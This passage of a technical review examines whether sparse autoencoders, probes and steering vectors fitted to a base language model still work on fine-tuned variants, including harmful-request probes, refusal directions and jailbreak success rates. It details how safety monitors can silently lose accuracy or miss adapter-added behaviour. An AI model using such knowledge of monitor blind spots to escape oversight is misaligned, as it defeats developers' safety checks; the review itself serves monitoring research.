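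FVU barely rose for the two Qwen models. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the many conversations in the Qwen base models' pretraining data. If they are right, how well an SAE transfers depends partly on how closely the base model's training data resembled the variant's, as well as on how much the weights changed.

The researchers also trained SAEs on the chat models, using conversations. The base SAEs did about 9 per cent worse than these, even though the chat SAEs had seen only a quarter as many tokens. This gap again combines the effects of the model and the text, because only the chat SAEs were trained on conversations. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for conversations would be a fairer comparison and might close much of the gap.

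Second-generation Gemma models are among the pairs that transferred well, so the 2024 failure was not typical of the Gemma family. However, the study measured only reconstruction error, and the results for Mistral's mathematics variant show that the effect on the loss can be quite different.

### The case for feature drift

Fine-tuning noticeably changes the activations for a sizeable minority of tokens, so similarity between the two models' activations may not fully explain these results. Galichin and colleagues ran both models of each pair on the same 10 million tokens of web text and compared the activations token by token. Across the six pairs, the median share of tokens with a cosine similarity below 0.9 was 13.0 per cent in the early layers, 17.1 per cent in the middle layers and 12.7 per cent in the late layers.

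They then examined only these tokens, using two measures. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

ER = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

with both terms averaged over tokens. If the SAE reproduced everything in the chat activation except what fine-tuning had changed, its output would equal the base activation and the ratio would be 1. The measured ratios ran from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base dictionary must be able to express at least part of the change.

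The intersection ratio is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per activation, the two models share about 18 features at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features fire, which they call feature drift. If so, a base model's SAE would transfer because the chat model still uses the same directions in different combinations. As evidence, they cite earlier studies in which features linked to toxic behaviour, or to backtracking during reasoning, already existed in the base model and fine-tuning strengthened them.

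There is good evidence that existing features account for part of the change, but it doesn't rule out new ones. At a ratio of 0.7, the SAE's squared error is still 70 per cent of the squared size of the change. Researchers who trained crosscoders on both models of a pair have also found features specific to the chat model. Galichin and colleagues call their account "not exhaustive".

The low intersection ratios are harder to interpret. The paper says they could mean either that the features have been reassigned or that the SAE represents these activations poorly. It rules out poor representation because FVU rises so little overall, but that figure is an average over all tokens in the conversations, while the intersection ratios cover only about the most changed sixth of tokens in web text. An SAE that keeps exactly 100 features also has many candidates close to the cut-off, and any sizeable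 change in the activation will swap some of them. Applying a random change of the same size would show how much of the turnover comes from this swapping.

### How much change a cosine of 0.96 allows

A cosine similarity close to 1 suggests that two activations are nearly the same, but this depends on what they have in common. Take two activations a and b of equal length. Their squared distance is

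‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2(1 − cos) · ‖a‖²

With a cosine of 0.96, this is 8 per cent of the squared length.

Activations from different texts often share a large mean, which carries no information about any particular text. Suppose that this mean is the same in both models, accounts for 80 per cent of each activation's squared length, and is at right angles to the remainder. Subtracting it leaves the difference between a and b unchanged, but leaves only 20 per cent of each activation's squared length. The squared length of the difference is then 8/20, or 40 per cent, of each remainder's squared length, and the cosine similarity of the remainders is only 0.80.

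The 80 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation matters for SAEs because they subtract an offset before encoding and so respond mostly to the remainder. Their thresholds can then magnify a change. Suppose a feature fires only when the activation's component along its encoder direction exceeds 1. If fine-tuning reduces that component from 1.1 to 0.9, the component falls by 18 per cent, but the feature's value drops from 1.1 to zero.

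Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a contrast of this kind in Gemma 3 1B. The starting point was the instruction-tuned version of the model, not a pretrained base, and the SAEs came from a public set trained on that same version. Chopra fine-tuned all the model's weights separately on four tasks and compared activations and SAE feature values before and after on the same held-out texts. These are the average cosine similarities at the end of training, for SAEs with 262,144 features:

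| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The first three tasks used 2,000 training examples each and the last used only 50, which may be why the tool-calling model changed least. The similarity between feature values fell gradually during training and ended much lower at layer 22 of 26 than at layer 7.

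Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning. That may be true, but the shared mean and the thresholds would lower the similarity between feature values even if every feature kept its meaning, so neither column measures the true amount of change. A useful baseline would be the drop in similarity after adding a random change of the same size to the activations, or after giving the model a paraphrase of the same text. The numbers do show that high cosine similarity between activations is not enough to conclude that the same features fire.

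### Tracking training with one fixed dictionary

If features keep their meaning during fine-tuning, a fixed SAE can show what training changes. Chopra found the main directions in which the activations had moved and used a fixed SAE to check which features a step along them switches on or off. An AI model then grouped the features by their existing descriptions. At layer 22, features described as relating to code were the largest group after training on sentence pairs (40 per cent) and on mathematics (25 per cent), although neither task involves programming.

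These groups are tiny, however. The method takes the ten most affected features for each selected direction, so the percentages correspond to four features out of ten and five out of twenty. The same problem affects the finding that training a model to refuse harmful requests mainly alters early layers. The count was 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but only because the method had selected three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

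Reinforcement learning seems to change fewer features. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model, on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers in the required format. They saved 13 versions of the model over 600 training steps and used one SAE, with 12,288 features and 32 active at a time, to compare the activations at the last token of each prompt. At layer 27 of 28, the overlap between the features active in the starting model and those active in the trained one fell from 1.0 to 0.716, on the same scale as the intersection ratio. FVU rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, so the active features can evidently change a good deal while reconstruction error stays nearly the same.

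The stable FVU does not show that a base model's SAE transfers to a variant trained with reinforcement learning, because the researchers trained their SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and all the later versions. Pooling makes the comparison between versions fairer, since the dictionary doesn't favour the starting model, but it also makes a stable FVU likely. The SAE leaves more than half of the variance unexplained throughout, so it would not detect changes in the unexplained part.

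The most strengthened features fire on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the delimiters around formulas, while the most weakened ones fire on things such as the objects and units in a problem. When answers had to be both correct and in the right format, adding the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activations raised its score from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, about the same as the trained model's 17.5 per cent. When Du and colleagues ignored the format, the starting model scored 27.5 per cent without the added directions and 33.3 per cent with them, and the trained model scored 30.8 per cent, with widely overlapping margins of error. The directions thus reproduce mainly a change in format, as the features' labels also suggest.

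Longer training improved mathematical ability more. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. The features that seemed to matter for arithmetic were also harder to use than the formatting features. Suppressing them in the trained model lowered its accuracy, but adding them to the starting model recovered only a small part of the gain from training.

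In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning on mathematics instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another chat model, on 817 worked solutions and compared its features at layer 25 before and after. The 100 most changed features, about 0.35 per cent of the 28,672 in the dictionary, accounted for 25 per cent of the total change. The change was therefore strongly concentrated, though most of it was in other features. Setting the most changed features to zero quickly reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics, while setting random ones to zero did not.

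Many of these changes can be predicted without any training. Zhang and colleagues put worked solutions into the original model's prompt and recorded which features changed most. Of the top 100, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most under fine-tuning. The overlap was 62 for a variant trained on code and 57 for one trained on health conversations. This is some of the better evidence for feature drift, because a prompt doesn't change the weights and can only make the model use what it already has. The overlap suggests that fine-tuning is at least partly doing the same. The overlap was much lower for reinforcement learning.

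Zhang and colleagues interpret their results as changes in concepts by assuming that a feature usually stands for the same concept after fine-tuning. They cite earlier work on Gemma to support this assumption but do not test it on their own variant. Their predictions don't require the assumption, because they concern only which features change.

### SAEs trained on the adapter's contribution

Prasanth K raises a more serious objection to relying on base SAEs. If a variant differs from its base model by a LoRA adapter, subtracting the base activation from the variant's isolates what the adapter added. He did this at six layers of Gemma-2-9B, with adapters of four ranks trained on 10,000 general instructions. He then compared the base model's Gemma Scope SAEs with new SAEs trained on the differences alone.

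The new SAEs' error on held-out text was 46 to 86 per cent lower than the base SAEs' across all 24 cases. The length of the error divided by the length of the difference vector was between 0.34 and 0.65 for the new SAEs and between 1.13 and 2.46 for the base SAEs. Outputting zero every time would give a ratio of 1, so it would have been more accurate than using the base SAEs. Prasanth K argues that safety checks that use a base model's SAE may therefore miss what an adapter has added.

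Part of this failure comes from the test. The base SAE learned to reconstruct whole activations, including their mean, and it adds a fixed offset to every output. A difference vector has had the base activation removed, so the SAE never saw inputs like it in training. The error is highest at layer 5, where the differences have an average length of about 20, and lowest at or near the later layers, where the differences are longer, averaging more than 300 at layer 38. A fixed offset would produce roughly this pattern, because it matters more when the vector is short. SAEs are also nonlinear, so one that reconstructs the difference poorly may still reconstruct the variant's whole activation well.

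The comparison of the dictionaries is weak evidence too. For each feature of the new SAEs, Prasanth K found the most similar direction in the base dictionary, and the average cosine similarity was only 0.071. The best match among 16,384 random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.067, so the new features match the old ones hardly better than chance. Prasanth K instead uses a baseline of about zero, which is the expected value for a single random pair. The new features may be new directions, but the same result would appear if training had barely moved many of them from their random starting values. Bhalla and colleagues found that even two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can match only weakly, and Prasanth K acknowledges that he lacks such a comparison for Gemma. He also used only one training run per adapter. The variants gave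 the same outputs as the base model on his test prompts, so nothing links the differences between the dictionaries to a change in behaviour.

The worry remains despite these criticisms, because an average can hide a small contribution. Suppose an adapter contributes 3 per cent of the variance of a variant's activations and the base SAE misses that contribution completely. FVU then rises by only about three points, as much as Galichin and colleagues found when they moved from base to chat models and described the transfer as effective. Their explained ratios show that the base SAEs captured some of the change on the tokens where it was largest, but the SAEs could still have missed a substantial part. In month arithmetic, copying only 16 of 4,096 directions recovered most of an adapter's benefit, so even a small part that an SAE misses could account for most of it.

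An SAE trained on the differences is useful for finding such a contribution, but it describes only one adapter, so it cannot replace a dictionary meant to work across many variants. Whether it explains behaviour still needs to be tested on an adapter that changes behaviour.

### Why good reconstruction does not preserve a label

Good reconstruction does not show that a feature's label still holds. Researchers or their AI models label a feature by looking at the texts on which it fires, and reconstruction error doesn't depend on those texts. In the earlier delivery company example, where prompts about Saturday land on Monday's point, the base SAE reconstructs their activations as well as before. But the feature labelled "Monday" now also fires on Saturday, so a monitor that uses it to count Monday orders miscounts them. If feature drift is the main reason SAEs transfer, this problem should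 be common, since drift means that features fire in new contexts while the dictionary still reconstructs activations well.

Kutsyk's team came closer to testing labels directly. For about 1,000 features, they computed the correlation between how strongly each feature fired in the base model and in the variant on the same tokens. The average was 0.958 for the mathematics variant of Mistral-7B, so most of the features fired about as strongly on the same general text in both models. Because the sample contained only general text, the test would not detect a feature that had also begun to fire on mathematics. The team also did not check the labels by reading the texts.

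In the Python variant of Gemma 2B, the correlation averaged only 0.39 but was above 0.8 for about a tenth of the features. A few labels may therefore still be valid even where reconstruction has failed, although Kutsyk's team caution that this could be noise.

Chat models have a direction in their activations associated with refusing harmful requests. In a case study on Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues tried to replace the chat model's refusal direction with the SAE features that most strongly distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the base model. The features did not work as a substitute, even though the SAE they came from reconstructs the chat model's activations nearly as well as the base model's.

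## Using a base model's probes and steering vectors on a variant

A linear probe uses a single direction, so fine-tuning has fewer ways to break it than to break an SAE with thousands of features. But a broken probe is harder to detect, because it still returns a score for any activation, while an SAE that fits a variant badly has a high reconstruction error. Checking whether a base model's probe still tracks its concept in a variant therefore requires labelled prompts.

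### A harmful-request probe on eight variants

Tsatsos ran this test on four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The study includes two variants of each: DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model and the original developer's instruction-tuned chat model.

The probes learned from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share their alarming words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, for example, and "How can I kill a person?" is not. Each probe is a logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, and it reads one layer's activations averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt that he had left out of its training. He then applied it to the variants without changing anything, including the means and standard deviations that it uses to rescale activations. The table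 gives the AUC, here the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one:

| Base model | Base probe on the base model | Base probe on the distilled model | Distilled model's own probe | Base probe on the chat model | Chat model's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
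| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Moving a probe to a variant changed its AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. The uncertainty is larger than most of these changes. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the confidence interval includes a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that his intervals are too narrow because the eight training sets overlap.

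A base model's probe can keep its AUC on a variant and still score 0.006 to 0.033 lower than a probe trained on that variant. This is because the classes are slightly easier to separate in the variants than in their base models.

Tsatsos also built an independent set of prompts, mostly from the OR-Bench benchmark, with 655 toxic prompts, 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful, and 500 ordinary instructions from another source. Telling the toxic prompts from the benign ones that sound harmful is harder, and the probes' AUC on the base models was between 0.669 and 0.840. Using the same probes on the variants changed the AUC by −0.015 to +0.053. On the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, new probes would have scored about 0.06 higher than the reused ones.

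A probe that transfers well to a variant also keeps its faults. One fault is that the base probes partly detect wording. A classifier that uses short character sequences from the prompt instead of activations has an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, and the base probes score 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On the independent set, the classifier's AUC is 0.640, and the probes' lead shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.20. The lead is smallest for Llama-3.1-8B, where the confidence intervals overlap. The base probes also produce false positives. At their default threshold, they flag 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts, but also 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless ones that sound alarming.

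The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. All the base models are from the Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 families, all the distilled models come from one recipe, and the chat models received plain text instead of their usual chat format. Tsatsos measured whether activations separate the prompts, but not whether the models refused them. He also tried variants trained only by reinforcement learning, but their activations were nearly identical to the base models' (an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), so he could not use them to test whether a probe still works after activations change.

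### Why a 35-degree rotation costs so little

The activations in the other variants had changed considerably. Tsatsos defines the safety direction as the average activation over unsafe prompts minus the average over safe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees, and instruction tuning rotated it by 17.1 to 33.6 degrees. The size of the rotation did not predict how the AUC changed.

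Distillation also rotates directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 of these as controls, using the same method as for the safety direction. Thirty-five came from arbitrary ways of splitting the groups of prompts in half, and the other three from whether a prompt starts with "How", contains a capitalised word after the first, or is longer than the median. The control directions rotated by amounts comparable to the safety direction, and the one for length rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

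A simple model shows how much damage such an angle should do. Suppose the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two clouds, each with the same spread in every direction, and the centres lie 3 standard deviations apart. The best probe direction runs from one centre to the other. Its AUC is Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.983, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If fine-tuning turns the line between the centres by an angle θ but leaves its length and the spread alone, the old probe sees a separation of 3 cos θ:

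| Rotation | Separation along the probe | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.983 |
| 17° | 2.87 | 0.979 |
| 35° | 2.46 | 0.959 |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.856 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 |

The cosine falls slowly at first, so the probe loses little AUC until the angle is large. A probe that starts with a lower AUC loses more. A rotation of 35 degrees would lower an AUC of 0.90 to 0.85.

Even this estimate overstates the loss that Tsatsos measured. Multiplying the separation of each distilled model's own probe by the cosine of the rotation predicts AUCs of 0.833, 0.886, 0.889 and 0.932 for the base probes on the four distilled models. The measured AUCs are 0.875, 0.897, 0.903 and 0.942.

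One reason may be that the safety direction rotated by gaining a new component. In the same example, suppose fine-tuning keeps the separation of 3 along the old probe and adds a separation of 2.1 at right angles to it. The line between the centres turns by 35 degrees, but the old probe's AUC is still 0.983. A new probe could use both components to reach a separation of 3.66, which would fit the higher AUCs of the variants' own probes. The gain depends on the noise, however. If activations spread five times as widely along the added direction as along the old one, no probe can reach a separation above 3.03, and the old probe's separation of 3 is 99 per cent of that.

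Tsatsos similarly suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions the probe does not use. He treats the pattern as exploratory because it rests on four distilled models. On the chat models, the base probes sometimes kept more of their performance than the cosine predicts and sometimes less. The variants' own probes are also an imperfect standard, since each fits several thousand weights to about 400 prompts. If they perform poorly, the base probes look better by comparison.

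### A stable AUC with a moving threshold

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a monitor compares each score with a threshold. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging −1.5 for safe prompts and +1.5 for unsafe ones, and the threshold is 0. The probe catches 93 per cent of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 7 per cent of the safe ones. If fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same vector and this raises every score by 1, the AUC stays at 0.983, but the probe flags 31 per cent of the safe prompts. If every score fell by 1 instead, the probe would miss 31 per cent of the unsafe ones.

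A change of this kind occurred in Tsatsos's distilled models. The base probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the alarming but harmless prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones, even though the AUC on the same set hardly changed. Changing the prompts can make a threshold as unreliable as changing the model does. On the base models, a threshold set to catch 90 per cent of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. A base model's threshold therefore needs recalibrating for each variant and for the kind of requests the variant receives.

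### Estimates that a chat model refuses to give

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested probes that predict a number rather than a yes-or-no label such as harmful or harmless. They asked base models for quantities that chat models tend to refuse to estimate, such as a country's average IQ or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They then trained a linear probe to predict the base model's answer from its activation at the end of a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation. The probe's target was the model's answer rather than the true value because many of these questions have no reliable answer.

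The researchers applied the probes unchanged to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-6B. They compared the predictions with the numbers these models gave in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. For many attributes of countries and occupations, the base model's probe did about as well as a probe trained on the instruction-tuned model. For political figures and invented names, it often did much worse.

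A base model's probe can fail on the chat model even if fine-tuning did not move the representation. In many of the failed cases, a probe trained on the chat model itself also did poorly, so there was little for any linear probe to find. Instruction tuning may also have changed the model's answer, and a probe that still recovered the base model's estimate perfectly would then score badly.

The successes are also limited because the researchers measured them by correlation, which ignores a constant error or a change of scale. A probe that put every country's figure exactly 20 points too high would still have a perfect correlation. As with AUC, the result shows that the order survives instruction tuning, but someone who needs the actual values would have to check them separately.

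### Why writing asks more of the model than reading

Reading an activation with a probe does not affect the model, whereas steering writes to the activation, and every later layer then processes the altered vector. For a small push of strength α along a direction v, the output changes by roughly

α · Jv

where the matrix J records how sensitive the output is to each coordinate of the activation. A probe depends only on the activations at its own layer, while a steering vector also depends on J. Suppose an adapter changes only layers 20 to 32 of a model. For any given text, a probe at layer 15 returns exactly the same score as before. A steering vector at layer 15 could lose its effect, or have a different one, because the layers that process it are no longer the same.

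*Steering Awareness* (2025) used a LoRA adapter to train a model to detect vectors injected into its activations. A simple linear rule predicts fairly well what becomes of an injected vector as it passes through the model, with a cosine similarity to the actual change of 0.83 with the adapter and 0.79 without it. But the base and fine-tuned models have different rules, which predict different directions. When injected into the fine-tuned model, the change predicted by its own rule triggered detection, but the change predicted by the base model's rule did not.

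If fine-tuning only shifts all activations by the same amount, a probe's threshold needs correction but a steering vector doesn't, because the vector is a difference between activations.

The best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for steering, even in a single unchanged model. Suppose true and false statements differ on average by 3 along one axis and by 1 along another, and the activations of each class have a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The best probe relies mostly on the second axis, which is less noisy, and has an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.78 for projection onto the mean difference. But a step along the probe's direction moves the activation only 39 per cent as far along the mean difference as a step of the same length taken directly along it. The probe's direction will therefore steer less effectively if the model's behaviour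 depends on movement along the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B and in Qwen3.5-9B. They used a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. A small λ gives a direction that avoids noise, as a good probe does, and a very large λ gives the mean difference itself. To compare the directions fairly, they steered along each until it had changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

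For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. For truthfulness, directions near the best probe had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 but steered only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. A base model's probe may therefore steer a variant less strongly than the mean difference would, even if fine-tuning has changed nothing.

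### Steering vectors moved between variants

A direct test comes from Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They froze a model's weights, added one trainable vector to the residual stream at every layer, and trained these vectors by reinforcement learning to make the model solve more mathematics problems. They then inserted the vectors, unchanged, into other versions of the same model. The table gives the improvement as a share of what the receiving model gains from vectors trained on it:

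| Vectors trained on | Inserted into | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Chat model | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Base model | Mathematics model | 0.36 | 0.32 | no such model |
| Chat model | Base model | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Chat model | Mathematics model | 0.21 | 0.05 | no such model |
| Mathematics model | Base model | 0.32 | 0.74 | no such model |
| Mathematics model | Chat model | 0.31 | −0.34 | no such model |

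Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and instruction tuning largely preserve the directions. This describes the chat models, which keep more than half of the benefit of the base model's vectors, better than the mathematics models, which keep only about a third. Vectors from the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model made the corresponding chat model perform worse than it did without them, so two variants of the same family can be incompatible even if each benefits somewhat from the base model's vectors.

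The vectors may also work partly in ways that have little to do with mathematical concepts. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only at the last layer mainly makes the answer start with the word "To", and adding that word to the end of the prompt gives about three quarters of the same improvement. A vector that promotes a particular opening word should transfer easily if instruction tuning barely changes how tokens relate to one another in a model's embedding and output matrices. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) found this to be true for Llama 3. The transfer experiment used vectors at all layers, and it is unknown how much of their effect comes from promoting an opening word.

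Vectors for some concepts can transfer better than others between the same two models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, which had gone through instruction tuning or similar further training. The truthfulness direction was very similar in both, and interventions with it transferred well. The refusal direction differed, and the base model's direction had only limited use in the post-trained model. A plausible reason is that predicting ordinary text already requires a base model to distinguish true from false statements, while developers train chat models specifically to refuse.

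This result doesn't contradict Tsatsos's, because his probe detects harmful requests, not refusals. A variant could represent a request's harmfulness much as its base model does but respond to the request differently.

### Refusal after different kinds of training

How a model comes to refuse depends on the training method as well. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B by three methods:

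- supervised fine-tuning on example answers
- supervised fine-tuning on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request is safe
- ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers

Each variant's refusal direction was its average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. Each training method moved this direction away from the base model's in a different way. In all three model families, the directions from the variants trained on plain answers and on preferences were closer to each other than either was to the direction from the variant trained on reasoning.

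The angles alone would not rule out sharing a probe. In the later layers of Gemma, the angle between the directions for plain answers and for preferences grows from 37 to 44 degrees (the cosine similarity falls from 0.80 to 0.72). At these angles, a probe in the two-cloud example would still keep 72 to 80 per cent of the separation.

The parts of the model that produce a refusal changed more clearly. Nguyen and colleagues swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts, one component at a time, and measured the effect on the model's tendency to refuse. In the Llama variant trained on plain answers, the largest effect came from a single attention head in layer 30, which works against refusal. In the variant trained on reasoning, it came from the feed-forward part of layer 31, which promotes refusal. In the ORPO variant, the effect was spread over several feed-forward parts.

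The variants also responded differently to steering. The table gives the percentage of jailbreak prompts that succeeded before and after the researchers added the refusal direction with a strength of 20, in layers where that direction is prominent:

| Training method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 43.2 → 35.2 | 32.8 → 5.6 |
| Answers with reasoning | 36.0 → 17.2 | 32.4 → 30.8 |
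| Preferences (ORPO) | 3.2 → 2.8 | 16.4 → 7.6 |

In Gemma, steering helped most after training on reasoning, but it had almost no effect on the Qwen variant trained that way. The largest effect in the table was on another Qwen variant, where the same intervention also cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 59 to 30 per cent. A steering strength that is safe and effective on one variant can therefore be useless or harmful on another.

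These figures show how the response to steering differs between variants. They don't measure how much a transfer loses, because Nguyen and colleagues did not move a vector from one variant to another. The researchers also steered different layers in different variants, which accounts for some of the variation. The comparison of methods isn't perfectly controlled, because the ORPO variants learned from 11,179 prompts about safety, while the others learned from 20,000 prompts, four fifths of which were ordinary instructions. Each figure comes from a single run, and results vary between runs. When they ran the same Gemma ORPO variant twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

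### A comparison across model families

Sadeghi and Becker also measured how well probes and steering vectors for the same concepts transfer between their three models, which come from different families. Because the models have different widths and were trained separately, a direction from one has no meaning in another until a learned map translates it. They fitted linear maps between each pair of models on neutral text. They translated steering vectors with the map from the source model to the target, and probes with the transpose of the map from target to source, because the two transform differently.

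For truthfulness and sentiment, translated probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the receiving model's own above-chance performance. Translated mean differences, used as steering vectors, kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, less than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. For a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer, probes kept 89 to 96 per cent and steering vectors 30 to 79 per cent.

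The evidence for a difference is consistent but not strong. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive under criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. The AUCs of the original probes are also close to 1, where AUC falls only slightly even if much of the separation is lost. The probes kept only 65 to 79 per cent of the separation itself, and by that measure they did better than the steering vectors in nine comparisons instead of 11. The maps were less accurate on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment than on neutral text, so some of the steering loss may come from the translation.

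Moving a tool between model families is harder than moving it between variants of one base model, which share a width and a starting point and need no map. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for variants. The ranking is more relevant because it agrees with the argument that a steering vector depends on more of the model than a probe does. But fine-tuning can change one behaviour on purpose, as safety training does with refusal, and a comparison between families does not isolate that effect.

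### Reading and writing positions on a curve

All of these tests used single directions. For curved shapes, the closest to a direct test is the line-breaking experiment in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. The base model's probes for the character-count helix fitted the ordinary LoRA variant slightly better than they fitted the base model. That result covers one narrow adapter and concerns the quality of the fit, not whether each count was correct.

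A position on a curve is also easier to misread than a yes-or-no property. A probe for the weekday circle is affected much less by a tilt out of the plane than by a turn within it. If the circle moved by 35 degrees, the angle Tsatsos found for the safety direction, a tilt would put the probe's readings off by at most 5.7 degrees, while a turn would make it read every day as a neighbouring day. A circle with 100 values has steps of 3.6 degrees, so even the tilt would put some readings off by one or two steps.

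None of these studies steered a variant along a curve fitted to its base model. The result would probably depend on the steering method. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced part of the activation with a point on the curve. Doing this in a variant with the base model's curve would also undo any shift that fine-tuning had made in the replaced dimensions. Gupta and colleagues instead added the difference between two positions to the existing activation, which would leave such a shift in place. Both methods would push in the wrong direction if fine-tuning had rotated the circle within its plane.

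## Checking and repairing a tool across many variants

The size of the change in a variant's activations does not reliably predict whether a base model's tool will work on it. Tsatsos's harmful-request probe kept its AUC even though distillation had rotated the safety direction by up to 35 degrees. Steering vectors from one Qwen mathematics model, however, made the matching chat model worse. Each tool therefore needs to be tested on each variant. With a thousand variants, both the test and any repair must take little time and compute.

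### Five checks for a new variant

This procedure combines checks that the studies of transfer mostly ran separately:

1. Run identical tokens through both models and record the activations at the tool's layer. Some of the text should come from the variant's own use. If an SAE reconstructs the variant's activations badly, its error for the base model on the same text shows how much of the problem comes from the text instead of fine-tuning.
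2. Subtract each model's average activation and compare what remains. The difference between the two averages reveals a shift. The cosine similarity of the remainders reveals changes that a large shared mean can hide. For a known shape such as the weekday circle, a Procrustes alignment of the centroids also reveals a turn within the plane.
3. Score the tool on labelled examples from the variant's own use. This catches a variant that treats Saturday's orders as Monday's, or a probe that relied on wording that this variant's users don't share. For an SAE, read a sample of the texts on which the important features fire, and compare them with the features' descriptions.
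4. Reset the threshold on labelled examples. A probe can rank prompts as well as before and still raise many more false alarms, as happened on Tsatsos's distilled models.
5. If the tool is a steering vector, add it to both models' activations at several strengths, with a random vector of the same length as a baseline. Measure the intended behaviour and also performance on unrelated questions. This catches changes in later layers, which the other checks miss because they go no further than the tool's own layer.

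Comparing activations needs no labels, but it can't show that a tool works. It mainly helps to explain a failure and choose a repair.

Labeling the examples may cost more than the computation. If a monitor should flag only 1 per cent of harmless prompts, a threshold set with 100 harmless examples depends on a single prompt. With 500, about five lie above the threshold, and the true rate of false alarms could still be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 2 per cent. A separate set of 500 for each of 1,000 variants would require half a million labels. Variants with similar users can share one set when the labels depend only on the prompt. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions has the same label whichever variant receives it, so only the activations have to be computed again. Labels for a variant's own answers, such as whether it is lying, can't be shared.

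### Recalibrating, refitting and mapping back

Recalibration is the simplest repair because it changes only the probe's threshold. It fully corrects a shift that moves every score by the same amount, but it can't improve the order of the scores. If the order is poor, a developer can fit a new probe on some of the labelled examples from the third check and test it on the rest. On Tsatsos's variants, a new probe would have improved the AUC on XSTest only slightly.

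Another repair uses no labels. Run the same text through both models, and find the matrix M and offset c that best predict the base model's activation x from the variant's activation y:

x ≈ My + c

This is an affine map. Substituting it into the base model's probe gives a probe for the variant:

w·x + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·y + (w·c + b)

An SAE needs this map before its encoder and a map from base to variant after its decoder. A steering vector also needs the map from base to variant, but without the offset.

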